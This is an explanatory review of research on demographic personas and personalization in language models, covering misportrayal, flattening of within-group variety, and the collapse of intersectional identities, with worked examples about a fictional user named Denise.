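# Demographic inference and identity flattening in language-model personas and personalization

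## What are personas, personalization and demographic inference?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. ChatGPT and similar assistants run on such models. The prediction depends on everything in the input, so the same question can get different answers when the surrounding text describes different people. Researchers and companies use this property in two ways. They tell a model to answer as someone else, or they let it adapt its answers to the user. Both practices are described with the word "persona". *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes role-playing, where the persona belongs to the model, from personalization, where it belongs to the user.

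Either way, the description often consists of group memberships, such as age, race, sex, religion or political party. This becomes a problem when the model treats those memberships as a substitute for information about the individual.

Denise, an invented user, is a 44-year-old Black Republican who goes to church regularly. She supervises billing at a hospital in Georgia and is wondering whether to leave for a two-year nursing course. Surveys reach few people like her. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, point out that a single wave of a major US survey panel contains roughly thirty Black Republicans, men and women combined.

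### Four routes for group information

A model can imitate someone like Denise without her being present. A pollster who cannot find enough Black Republican women can write a persona prompt, which instructs the model to answer as a described person or group member. The basic version in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) gives age range, race, sex, country, education, party and ideology in three sentences, followed by the line "Now answer the survey question as this person would." The model returns an answer, or a spread of answers for many imagined respondents, and the pollster treats it as evidence about real people. This practice is called persona simulation. If the imitation is bad, Denise will probably never find out, but a company or a campaign may act on opinions that nobody like her holds.

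Now suppose Denise is the user and writes that she is a Black woman, a Republican and a churchgoer, then asks whether nursing is a sensible move. She gives the group information explicitly. Demographic conditioning means giving a model group attributes so that its output depends on them, and it covers both the pollster's prompt and Denise's statement. The two cases differ in who receives the answer and whether the description is of a real person.

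Her statement need not be in the same conversation. Something Denise said about her church in spring can affect the answer to a career question she asks in autumn. Personalization means adapting answers to the particular user, and a system can do this using stated facts, past conversations, stored memory or feedback. In an example from OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, a user once said she likes Thai food, and ChatGPT may take that into account when she asks about lunch. Users can also write custom instructions, which apply to every conversation (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025, *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*). More recently, OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that builds up ChatGPT's memory from many past chats without the user having to ask it to remember anything.

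That may be what she wants. If Denise mentioned church because she will not work Sunday shifts, a good adviser would remember it, since hospital wards run seven days a week. But if a model steers her toward a job at a religious charity because she goes to church, it is relying on an assumption about churchgoers. Both answers are "personalized" and start from the same stored fact.

Suppose instead that Denise never describes herself. Her messages still contain cues, perhaps a first name, a turn of phrase or a mention of choir practice. Demographic inference is a model's estimate of a user's group membership from cues the user did not offer as self-description. The estimate may appear in the model's response ("as a working mother, you...") or only as a pattern in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers look for such patterns with a linear probe, a simple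 classifier trained to predict an attribute from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations encode the attribute, but not that this information affects the answer.

For the case where it does affect the answer, Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, offer a small puzzle: "What color is a football?" The spelling "color" suggests an American, so the answer is brown. Someone who writes "colour" probably has a black and white ball in mind. Implicit personalization is a change in answers caused by identity cues the user did not ask the model to consider. Jin and colleagues give it a causal definition. Let $B$ be the background that the model infers and $Y$ its response, and keep the meaning of the question fixed. Implicit personalization occurs if there are two backgrounds $b_0$ and $b_1$ for which

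$$P(Y \mid do(B=b_0)) \neq P(Y \mid do(B=b_1)).$$

The $do$ marks an intervention, which means setting the background and checking whether the distribution of responses changes. The inequality can hold whether the change is good or bad. It holds for the football answer, which is a convenience, and it would also hold if a user who sounds poor got a worse explanation.

Companies also infer group membership on purpose. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a prediction system estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the general topics they discuss and the times of day they use ChatGPT. It can override a date of birth the user gave. If it mistakes an adult for a minor, she gets an email and can prove her age with a selfie or an identity document. If a model's activations merely encode a guess about Denise's race, she gets no comparable notice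 and has no comparable way to appeal.

Finally, the model may respond only to what Denise is talking about. Suppose she has been discussing care for her elderly mother, and the model gives more cautious career advice after any conversation about elder care. If women raise that subject more often than men do, women will get more cautious advice on average, although the model has not estimated anyone's sex. The topic is then a proxy, a feature that correlates with group membership and so produces group differences even when the group is unstated and the model does not infer it. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility for advice about subjects such as salaries, medicine and law.

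Proxy effects are easy to confuse with inference because both can produce the same gap between groups. Changing the user while keeping the topic the same separates the two. After the same conversation about their mother, Denise's brother would get the same cautious advice if the topic is responsible, but different advice if the model is reacting to a guess about the user's sex. The distinction also matters for repairs, because deleting the model's estimate of the user's sex would not remove a proxy effect.

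### Stereotyping, misportrayal and flattening

Group information can go wrong in several ways once it arrives, and the everyday word "stereotype" covers too many of them.

Stereotyping, in the narrow sense, is applying a belief about a group to an individual without evidence about that individual. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, similarly describe stereotypes as overgeneralizations about a person's characteristics based on her demographic group. A model that recommends nursing to Denise on the grounds that women like caring work is stereotyping her. This would be true even if most women did like caring work and Denise were one of them, because the model had no evidence about Denise.

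Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, use "misportrayal" for portrayals of a group that resemble what outsiders think of it more than what its members say of themselves. They trace the problem to the training text. People seldom label their own posts online with their race or disability, so when a phrase like "Black Republican" appears, an outsider may well have written it. A simulated Denise might then talk at length about being torn between her race and her party, because commentators find that interesting about people like her, while the real Denise might rather talk about property taxes.

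Flattening is a loss of real differences. One of its two forms is a loss of difference among the members of a group. For example, a model simulating a thousand Black Republicans may give nearly the same answer about immigration every time, while even thirty real ones will disagree. Wang and colleagues trace this to the training objective, which rewards a model for producing likelier text and so does little to make it reproduce the full range of things people might say. Researchers can measure this pull toward the middle by comparing a model's answers with the group centroid, which is the group's average or median answer.

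The other form of flattening is a loss of difference between a subgroup and the larger groups that contain it. A persona prompt describes a Black Republican woman, and the model answers as a generic Republican or a generic Black woman. The two forms can occur separately. The opinions of a thousand simulated Black Republican women might vary as much as real people's do but still center on those of white Republicans. Or they might all match the average for Black Republican women, with no variation. More randomness in the output could increase variation within the group, but there is no reason to expect it to restore an identity that the model has dropped.

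Legal scholars described the problem of the lost subgroup long before language models existed. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, introduced the idea now called intersectionality partly through a lawsuit that five Black women brought against General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs when it laid people off by seniority. The court allowed a claim about race or a claim about sex, but not a combination of the two. Because General Motors had hired white women before 1964, the court found no past sex discrimination that the seniority system could perpetuate. Crenshaw called this a single-axis framework. Under it, courts used white women's experience as the model of sex discrimination and Black men's as the model of race discrimination, and protected Black women only where their experience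 matched one or the other. She compared Black women's position to standing in a traffic intersection, where an injury may come from cars in one direction or from several directions at once. Sometimes, she wrote, Black women experience discrimination as "not the sum of race and sex discrimination, but as Black women." An intersectional user is someone whose experience or views depend on several group memberships together. Denise may well be one, though Crenshaw's argument is about law and experience and does not predict how Denise would answer a poll.

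### From a group average to a person

Even a perfect description of Black Republican women as a group would not tell us what any one of them is like. Inferring an individual's traits from a group average is called the ecological fallacy. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, credit this point to Robinson's 1950 work. In their example from content moderation, white annotators may, on average, be more likely to label African-American Vernacular English as toxic, but that doesn't mean every white annotator is.

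A difference between group averages can reveal little about individuals. Suppose five churchgoers and five non-churchgoers rate how much they value job security over higher pay, from 0 to 100. The churchgoers answer 20, 35, 55, 70 and 85, and the others answer 15, 30, 50, 65 and 80. The averages are 53 and 48, so it is correct to report that these churchgoers care more about security on average. But in 10 of the 25 possible pairs of one churchgoer and one non-churchgoer, the non-churchgoer cares more. Knowing a person's group also barely helps in guessing their answer. Guessing the overall average of 50.5 for everybody misses by 20.5 points on average, while guessing each person's group average misses by 20.4.

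Suppose a model tells Denise to stay in her billing job because churchgoers value security. That is true of churchgoers as a group, but it is almost no evidence of what Denise values, since she could be the churchgoer who answered 20.

Group averages are still useful. Orlikowski and colleagues note that group attributes can help predict individual decisions as base rates or priors, which are starting estimates to revise when better evidence comes in. How useful these estimates are depends on how large the gap between groups is compared with the spread within them. If the question had been how many Sundays a year each person spends in church, the two lists might not have overlapped at all. A pollster who only wants the average for churchgoers can correctly report 53, but it is a fallacy to treat that average as a fact about Denise.

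### The hope and the doubt

If averages are such a poor guide to individuals, the obvious remedy is to ask each individual. Much of personalization rests on this hope. The motive is political as well as practical, because an assistant that behaves the same way and makes the same assumptions with everyone has to treat somebody's outlook as normal. If it instead serves each user according to her own values and circumstances, nobody has to choose which group's outlook the model adopts. Denise gets advice that fits her faith and finances, and a secular, liberal colleague gets advice that fits his views and finances.

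AI companies say something close to this. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) says the company is investing in personalization because no single set of behaviors is ever likely to suit everyone. In 2026, OpenAI wrote that its models follow users' instructions, within limits, because judging each instruction by its benefit to society would leave the company "adjudicating morality at a very broad level."

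In practice, personalization may bring group categories back. When Denise sends her first message, the system has only a sentence or two to go on, and whatever it assumes about the rest will suit some people better than others. OpenAI concedes that defaults are powerful and has raised the possibility of offering several for different perspectives and value systems. That would require a way to choose Denise's default, and her party, religion and country are the obvious criteria.

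More information about Denise should help. The extreme case is a digital twin, a simulation of one real person built from that person's own answers or interviews. But a record of Denise is always incomplete, and a model can fill the gaps with whatever usually goes along with the facts it has. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu consider users who state positions on guns and abortion but never name a party. A model could easily assume that these users hold the rest of a party's positions too. Over-inference means making claims about a user that go beyond what she has revealed. A long memory gives a model more material for such claims, but also more evidence against them.

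One can check whether a system is responding to Denise as an individual or to her demographic categories by changing her record. The advice she gets should change if she adds that she faints at the sight of blood, but not if someone edits only her race, unless she has asked about something to which race is relevant, such as scholarships for Black nursing students.

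## What happens when a model is told to answer as a member of a group?

A pollster who simulates Denise could check her answers by asking real Black Republican women the same questions. Wang and colleagues made this kind of comparison for sixteen broader identities in the founding study of misportrayal and flattening in personas. They ran it in the summer of 2023 on Llama-2-Chat 7B, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Newer models have replaced all four, so the study's design and explanations now matter more than its exact counts.

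### Insiders, imitators and models

The identities covered race, gender, age and disability, plus four combinations of race and gender such as Black women. For each identity, Wang and colleagues recruited 100 members of the group, who answered for themselves, and 100 non-members, who imitated a member. The study had 3,200 participants in all. Each model received an instruction such as "Speak from the perspective of a Black woman living in America" and gave 100 answers per question for each identity.

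Everyone answered in free text. A multiple-choice poll would show whether the simulated Denise opposes a gun law but not her reasons, and a persona can reach a plausible opinion for reasons that nobody in the group would give.

One question asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Two more asked for political opinions on the topics where a large election survey showed the biggest differences along that dimension of identity. For the combinations of race and gender, these topics were healthcare and guns. Participants also did annotation tasks of the kind that companies pay crowdworkers to do, judging whether short messages were toxic, or rewriting complaints in a positive tone.

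To detect misportrayal, the researchers tested whether a model's answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations or to the insiders' own accounts. They measured closeness in six ways, using shared words, sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and positions on a five-point scale. With four models, this gives 24 comparisons for the question about life in America and 48 for the two political questions. The table shows the number of comparisons in which the model was significantly closer to the outsiders.

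| Persona | Life in America (of 24) | Political opinions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

On the political questions, the personas of women (26 of 48) and Generation Z (27 of 48) also leaned toward the outsiders. In one example of this pattern, GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision and talked about "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", as if poor eyesight were the main thing such a person would bring to the subject.

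The 24 comparisons reuse the same answers, so 23 out of 24 is a consistent result but not 23 separate confirmations. Insiders and outsiders often gave similar answers, and where they did, a model being closer to the outsiders may not mean much. Some of the humans also seem to have used chatbots. One of the researchers read eight sets of 100 human answers and judged that 8 of the outsiders imitating women, and none of the women, had probably pasted in machine-written text. Two of the six measures use only the single closest human answer to each model answer, so even a few such texts could make a model look more like an outsider.

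The annotation tasks showed no misportrayal. But personas barely changed the models' answers on these tasks, and insiders and outsiders differed least on them, so the test had little to detect. Wang and colleagues conclude that replacing human annotators does less harm than replacing people describing their own lives. The null result doesn't show that a model can reproduce disagreement among annotators.

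Flattening was more widespread. On nearly every measure, for nearly every group, each model's 100 answers varied less than the 100 human ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five points on the scale. As non-binary people, the models often wrote about the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored. The actual non-binary participants were less uniform, and one of them uses both "he" and "they". (The scale measure has a weakness of its own: people placed their own answers on it, while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers.)

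The models also exaggerated the differences between groups, even more than the outsiders did, while making the simulated members of each group too similar to each other.

### Newer models and other ways of asking

"Speak from the perspective of a Black woman" may be a bad prompt. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers and found that researchers build persona prompts in different ways. Some write "You are a Hispanic woman", others "Think of a Hispanic woman", and others a short interview in which the interviewee states her own ethnicity and gender. The group label can be an ordinary description, a form-like list of categories, or only a title and surname such as "Ms. Hernandez". Lutz, Sen and colleagues combined the three formats with the three kinds of label to make nine prompt types, which they tested on five open models with 15 combinations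 of ethnicity and gender.

The researchers first asked the models for self-descriptions and counted "marked words", which appear significantly more often for one group than for a White or male reference group. Marked words included "strength", "resilience" and "ancestors" for Black women, "hospitality" and "faith" for Middle Eastern men, and "stubble" and "beer" for White men. Prompting with surnames or in an interview format reduced the number of marked words in all five models. The format sometimes made a large difference. When an English prompt told OLMo-2-32B to think of a Hispanic person, it wrote 98.8 percent of its self-descriptions in another language. When the same explicit label was used in an interview, it wrote none in another language.

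Using fewer marked words does not necessarily make a model's portrayal of a group more accurate, though. Lutz and colleagues had no human self-descriptions for comparison, so they reasoned that race and gender alone should not make people's self-descriptions easy to tell apart, and scored the models against that standard. To measure accuracy, they used 100 Pew Research Center opinion questions on which real groups do differ, and measured how far each model's spread of answers was from the group's. The gains were modest. In the best model, OLMo-2-7B, switching from "You are..." to an interview format cut the average distance from 0.14 to 0.12 when the prompt named the group explicitly, compared with 0.25 for random answers. The distance was 0.14 in every format that used surnames instead.

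The larger models did worse. Llama-3.3-70B put more than 99.9 percent of its probability on a single answer in 88 percent of cases, and its answers were further from real opinion than random ones. It was good at identifying the majority's answer in a group, but it answered as if every member agreed with the majority.

Surveys and self-descriptions both invite clichés, so *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026) used inkblots and abstract paintings to avoid familiar subjects. Three hundred people looked at four images each and named the objects, concepts and feeling that came to mind. GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.2-11B did the same when given prompts such as "You are a Republican". In a separate task, other participants and the same models predicted what each group would see.

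People's associations were varied and had almost nothing to do with their group. A language model guessing the group from the words was right 46 to 60 percent of the time, where chance is 50. The personas' associations were less varied than people's in all five domains the study covered, from political party to whether someone is a morning person. For party and gender, they also showed little group difference. Stereotypes appeared in the prediction task, where the classifier could tell GPT-4o mini's predictions for introverts from those for extroverts up to 99.9 percent of the time. With human predictions, its accuracy never exceeded 79 percent in any domain. The classifiers were the same two models that wrote the predictions, so they may have been recognizing their own clichés, although each model could also sort the other's answers.

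So a persona can be flat without being stereotyped. "You are a Republican" produced sameness, and "What would Republicans see?" produced caricature.

Zhao and colleagues then tried giving the model information about individuals. They showed GPT-4o mini one participant's actual associations for three images, with no group label, and asked what that person would say about a fourth. (The paper's abstract calls this fine-tuning, but it is prompting and doesn't change the model's weights.) They then paired participants who had seen the same image and measured how similar their answers were. Simulated pairs from the same group were more alike than human pairs in every domain, though less alike than when the prompt gave only a group label. Simulated pairs from different groups were nearly as similar as pairs from the same group. The simulation was right not to add a difference between groups such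 as men and women, but its answers were still too similar across all participants.

The researchers attribute this to the architecture of language models, but the experiment can't support that conclusion. GPT-4o mini is a small model, a person's answers to three inkblots reveal little about what they will see in a fourth, and this part of the study used a sampling setting that favors likely answers.

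Other work from 2026 also finds that describing people in more detail helps only partly. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), personas copied the gender, age, occupation, ethnicity and education of 50 real participants in a set of coordination games. The models' behavior moved closer to people's, but they still did much worse than humans when the task called for divergent answers. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that groups with substantially different opinions often get very similar persona answers. This is compatible with the exaggerated differences in the 2023 study because the two studies measured different things. A model can exaggerate how differently two groups talk while understating how much they disagree. Digital twins of real individuals also varied less than people on 154 of 164 outcomes in a large study that *Distribution-First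 Population Simulation* (2026) cites.

### Why personas sound like outsiders

Wang and colleagues trace misportrayal to training text that names a group but may come from outsiders. This would explain the odd result for White personas, because White Americans seldom mention being White, so other people may well have written much of the text that mentions it. It would also explain why the effect is strong for non-binary people and people with impaired vision, whom others discuss a great deal.

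If this explanation is right, cues that usually accompany an author, such as the names in bylines and usernames, should work better than group labels. Wang and colleagues replaced the labels for four groups with names like Ebony Washington and Connor Miller. For Black men and women, the names often moved the answers part of the way toward the insiders' accounts, though Llama-2's answers as Black men were among the exceptions. White names helped less. The success of the interview format also fits the explanation, because interviewees apply the label to themselves.

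But a name may instead help because it is a weaker hint than an explicit label, so the model may talk less about the group. If real members don't dwell on their identity either, the answers will move closer to theirs, regardless of who wrote the training text. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train models on text labeled with its authors' identities and see whether misportrayal shrinks. Wang and colleagues make no claims about models trained that way. Their account of misportrayal fits the results well, but nobody has tested it directly.

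### Does the training objective cause flattening?

Wang and colleagues blame flattening on cross-entropy, the standard measure of error that models are trained to minimize. But a model that always favors the likelier answer does not minimize it.

Suppose that 60 percent of Black Republican women support a school voucher plan and 40 percent oppose it, and that the training text contains their answers in exactly those proportions. Let $q$ be the probability the model gives to "support". Cross-entropy charges the model $-\ln$ of the probability it gave to whichever answer actually appears, so the average loss is

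$$L(q) = -0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.6/q = 0.4/(1-q)$, so the loss is lowest at $q = 0.6$, where it equals 0.673. Leaning further toward the majority raises the loss to 0.984 at $q = 0.9$ and 1.848 at $q = 0.99$. At $q = 1$ it is infinite, because the model assigns zero probability to something that 40 percent of the women say. Cross-entropy scores the whole distribution. If training instead counted only how often a single guess was right, the best strategy would be to always guess the majority answer.

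Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, prove a general version of this point. They measure variety by the collision probability $C$, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. For the 60/40 split it is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, and for a model that answers 90/10 it is 0.82. If $p$ is the true distribution and $q$ now stands for the model's, then

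$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)},$$

where the KL divergence on the right is the amount by which the model's cross-entropy exceeds the lowest possible value. In the voucher example the excess is 0.311 and its square root is 0.56, comfortably above the actual gap of 0.30. As the excess shrinks to zero, the gap has to disappear as well.

Pretraining can still produce a flat model in at least two ways. First, the model learns the distribution of text, which may differ from the distribution of opinions. If the 40 percent of Black Republican women who oppose vouchers rarely post about them, or if most sentences about the group's views on vouchers come from pundits who assume they all agree, the text may be split 90/10. A perfectly trained model will then answer 90/10. In that case, flattening has the same source as misportrayal, which is the training text rather than the loss function.

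Real models never reach the minimum, especially for groups that appear rarely. Skobelev and colleagues show that the error from limited data has three parts. Two of them, the variation between training runs and the square of the average error, always make answers more uniform. The third can make answers more or less uniform, depending on how the average error lines up with the true distribution. When they trained thousands of small models on artificial languages with known probabilities, some came out too uniform and others too varied. Incomplete learning therefore doesn't guarantee flattening, and when models estimate survey distributions for a group, their estimates can be more spread out than the real distributions.

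The same researchers also tested the remedy their theorem suggests. They gave four instruction-tuned models demographic personas and questions from three large surveys, including the US General Social Survey. In three of the models, for the typical question and group, two answers from the same persona initially matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as answers from two real group members. The fourth model was close to the human level. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on real people's answers using ordinary cross-entropy. With more than roughly 3,000 examples, the typical ratio was within 10 percent of the human level for every model on every survey.

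That is hard to square with the idea that cross-entropy itself causes flattening, since here it removed the problem once the data consisted of people's actual answers. (Having the right amount of variety doesn't guarantee the right opinions, of course. A model that answers 40/60 has the same collision probability as a group that splits 60/40.)

### What tuning and decoding add

After pretraining, companies tune a model to follow instructions and give answers that people like. All four models in the 2023 study had some tuning of this kind, including Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, which was instruction-tuned on data without refusals and moralizing. The study's results therefore don't show whether pretraining or tuning made the personas flat.

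In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) compared models before and after tuning. In their main test, which didn't involve groups, they asked a model to answer A with 70 percent probability and B with 30 percent, then repeated the request 200 times. GPT-4o answered A every time. Across five tasks like this, they measured how much probability the models assigned to the wrong answers relative to the requested split. The average was about 0.2 for pretrained versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, and 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54 for the tuned versions. In the OLMo 2 family, which includes a published model from each training stage, the error rose at every stage, from 0.24 after pretraining to 0.44 at the end. More pretraining on computer code didn't increase the error in this way.

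Researchers gave GPT-4o personas with six demographic attributes and asked each persona the same opinion question 50 times. In 57 percent of the cases they checked, all 50 answers were identical. One person might well give the same answer 50 times, but a description such as "a 44-year-old Black Republican woman with a college degree" fits many people, who don't all agree.

Human raters may be part of the reason. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer familiar, typical text, so a model trained on their preferences learns to produce more of it. In a dataset of rated answers, they compared 6,874 pairs of equally correct responses and found that raters tended to score the more typical one as more helpful. If several answers are equally good, the tuned model $\pi^*$ relates to the original $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by

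$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is how strongly raters prefer typical text, and $\beta$ is how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behavior. Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which exaggerates existing majorities. The 60/40 split on vouchers becomes 69/31 with $\gamma = 2$ and 88/12 with $\gamma = 5$. Raters' preference for answers that sound familiar is enough to cause this, even if no rater favors either side of the voucher debate.

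Preference tuning can't be the whole cause, though. According to Jang and colleagues, the tuned Mistral model learned from example answers without reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it still did much worse than its pretrained version. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracked the Olmo 3 models through each stage of tuning and found that the choice of examples matters a great deal. One version imitated reasoning examples from just two other models and lost 62 percent of its diversity of meaning at that stage. A version with broader sources was 38 percent below the original at the same stage, then lost another 23 points in preference tuning. Models that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93 percent of their diversity.

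The first version lost an especially large share of its diversity, 78 percent, on a set of conversations about contested values. Its answers still varied in wording but converged in meaning, so a pollster skimming a few hundred of them could easily miss the problem. On math and coding tasks, part of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers, so losing that part did no harm. That defense is much weaker for a question about vouchers, where neither side is the wrong answer.

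Decoding, the step that turns probabilities into text, can flatten answers further. Its main setting, temperature, leaves the model's probabilities unchanged at 1 and favors the more likely options at lower values. A 60/40 split becomes about 64/36 at 0.7 and 100/0 at zero. A researcher who sets the temperature to zero to make results reproducible will therefore get the same answer from every simulated member of a group, even if the model has learned the split perfectly.

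### Partial remedies

Wang and colleagues tried raising the temperature to make GPT-4's answers more varied. Its words became as varied as people's only at 1.4, when it was writing gibberish, and its answers were still less varied than people's on the three measures of meaning and opinion. The results from Jang and colleagues help to explain why. In some of their tests, GPT-4o favored one answer so heavily that restoring a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, while the service allows at most 2.

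Names helped Black personas sound more like insiders, but no surname signals impaired vision or a non-binary identity, and personas of those groups were among the most consistently misportrayed. A name also works only if the model associates it with the right group, and a name like "Denise" would give a model very little information. Lutz and colleagues used surnames common among Black Americans, but a model portrayed "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a history enthusiast from Paris.

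If the aim is only to collect many different ideas, group identities may be unnecessary. Wang and colleagues asked models for reactions to a friend moving to another planet, possible harms from an app for renting personalities, and views on chatbots in therapy. They compared demographic personas with ones based on political leanings, Myers-Briggs types, astrological signs and short invented biographies ("i have a cat named george"). The biographies generally produced the widest range of answers in three of the four models, although one measure overstated that range because the answers kept repeating details from the biography. In the fourth model, astrological signs and Myers-Briggs types did well. No model needed a demographic persona to reach its widest range. Leaving out demographics also avoids mannerisms such as GPT-4 opening with "Hey girl!" as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" as a White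 man. The alternatives are useful for brainstorming, but a pollster can't use them to learn what Black Republican women think.

Asking a model to describe a group works better for estimating the distribution of its answers than asking the model to impersonate members one at a time. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to estimate how the public's answers to a Pew question would be distributed, the error was 0.22, compared with 0.46 for the pooled answers of 100 personas. *Verbalized Sampling* applies the same idea to other tasks by asking for several responses along with their probabilities. Neither method provides individual respondents. For studies that need them, Jang and colleagues suggest varying the order of the options and the phrasing of the question across personas, which reduced the error to 0.36. This also brought the gap between Democratic and Republican personas closer to the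 real one, so the added variety was not just noise.

In the survey experiments, fine-tuning on real answers increased variety the most, but fine-tuning does not always help. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) tested eight models and found that in two cases where developers had fine-tuned a model to play personas, its simulated population became less diverse. The models that matched individual descriptions most faithfully also produced the most polarized populations. Training on how real members of a group answered, in their real proportions, seems to help. Skobelev and colleagues scored their models only where at least 60 members of a group had answered a question. A single wave of a major survey panel includes well under 60 Black Republican women, which is why the pollster simulated Denise.

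## What happens when a persona has more than one identity?

The pollster who simulates Denise puts at least three identities into the prompt: Black, Republican and female. Many tests of personas check one attribute at a time, so they can't show whether a model uses all three. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (October 2026) still tests attributes separately and lists this among its limitations.

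Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested subgroups defined by up to three of seven attributes: age, gender, race, income, party, religion and education. Using 15 waves of Pew's American Trends Panel from 2017 to 2021, they calculated how each subgroup had answered each question if at least 20 of its members had answered it. If a wave included 30 Black Republicans, that subgroup would meet the minimum, but Black Republican men and Black Republican women could not both meet it.

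Eight models then received the same descriptions. In the main experiment, each model had to distribute 1,000 hypothetical people who fit a description across the possible answers, rather than play one person.

### Steering and bias

One survey question asked how much people worry about paying their bills. Of the whole population, 34 percent answered "a lot", 40 percent "a little" and 26 percent "not at all". Among people earning $100,000 or more, the shares were 12, 43 and 45 percent. Subtracting the population's shares from the group's gives the steering vector, which describes how membership of the group shifts opinion:

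$$s_g = p_g - p_{\text{pop}} = (-0.22,\ +0.03,\ +0.19).$$

Its size is half the sum of the absolute values, which is 0.22 here, so 22 percent of the high earners would have to change their answers to match the population.

One can also compute a model's steering vectors by comparing, for example, its simulated high earners with its simulated average American. GPT-4o-mini shifted high earners in roughly the right direction but by 0.55, or 2.5 times too far. On a question about worrying over jobs, real Hispanic respondents differed from the population by 0.23, but GPT-4o-mini gave its simulated Hispanic respondents exactly the same answers as its simulated average American.

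The bias vector is the group's simulated shares minus its real shares, $e_g = \hat{p}_g - p_g$. If 20 percent of the simulated high earners worried a lot, compared with 12 percent of the real ones, the first entry would be +0.08.

Even with one attribute at a time, GPT-4o-mini's responses did not reflect which attributes affect opinion most. Among real people, religion had the largest effect in most survey waves, and race had the largest effect on opinions about crime and the economy. In the model's responses, party had the largest effect on 12 of the 15 topics. The model's average effects for party and gender were nearly twice their real size, while those for race and religion were about right.

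### A contest between one identity and two

A model's answer for Black Republicans doesn't by itself show whether the model used race, party or both, so Rennard and Xypolopoulos look at its mistakes. If a model misjudges Black people in one way and Republicans in another, its answer for Black Republicans should contain both mistakes when it used both identities, and only one when it ignored the other.

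In an invented example, the three answers to a question about bills are "a lot", "a little" and "not at all". For Black respondents, the model overstates "a lot" by 10 points and understates "a little" by 10. For Republicans, it overstates "a little" by 10 and understates "not at all" by 10. Adding the two sets of errors gives +10, 0 and −10 for the three answers, in that order. The model's actual errors for Black Republicans are +9, −7 and −2, which are close to the errors for Black respondents alone (+10, −10 and 0).

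The researchers score the resemblance by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the invented case, the actual error has a similarity of 0.67 to the sum, 0.98 to the race error and −0.31 to the party error, so it most resembles the error for a single identity, race. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors, so if a model used both identities at half strength, its error would still most resemble the sum.

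Across the eight models, a single identity won in 75 to 81 percent of profile-question pairs (78.4 percent for GPT-4o-mini).

The comparison favors single identities, because either of the two can be the best match, while there is only one sum. If the errors for the two identities point in nearly the same direction, random variation between runs can also determine which option matches best. The 78 percent figure therefore shouldn't be read as how often the model ignores an identity.

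To find out what the number means, the researchers built artificial cases in which they knew the truth. In one set, they added GPT-4o-mini's two measured errors together. In the other, they kept only the larger error. They then disturbed both sets with noise taken from the differences between repeated runs of the model. A single identity won 40.3 percent of contests in the first set and 84.3 percent in the second. The real result lies close to the second figure:

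$$\frac{78.4 - 40.3}{84.3 - 40.3} = 0.87.$$

On this scale, 0 means the model fully combines the two identities and 1 means it collapses completely onto one. After the researchers recalibrated the scale using each model's own noise, the eight models scored between 0.83 and 0.95. The contest can't distinguish dropping one identity altogether from giving the other far more weight, so "collapse" covers both.

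A general error that affects every persona could also distort the comparison, since $e_A + e_B$ counts it twice. GPT-4o-mini has a large error of this kind, as even its average American is far from the real one. Replacing the sum with $e_A + e_B - e_{\text{pop}}$, where $e_{\text{pop}}$ is the error for the average American, removes the double counting. With this correction, the scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.95, so the double counting doesn't produce the collapse.

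A third identity adds almost nothing. In the seven models tested with three identities, the sum of all three was the closest match to the model's error in only 8 to 10 percent of comparisons. In artificial cases, that figure was 67 percent for a model that combined all three identities and 7 percent for one that collapsed them into one. The error for three identities usually looked most like the error for some pair of them, and most pairs had already collapsed into a single identity.

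Changing the prompt didn't help. Instructions to reason step by step barely changed the win rate for single identities in GPT-4o-mini (from 79.4 to 79.0 percent) and raised it in Claude Haiku 4.5 (from 79.7 to 85.5 percent). Explicit instructions to integrate both identities also failed. The same attribute usually dominated when the order was reversed, so the models weren't simply favoring whichever came first.

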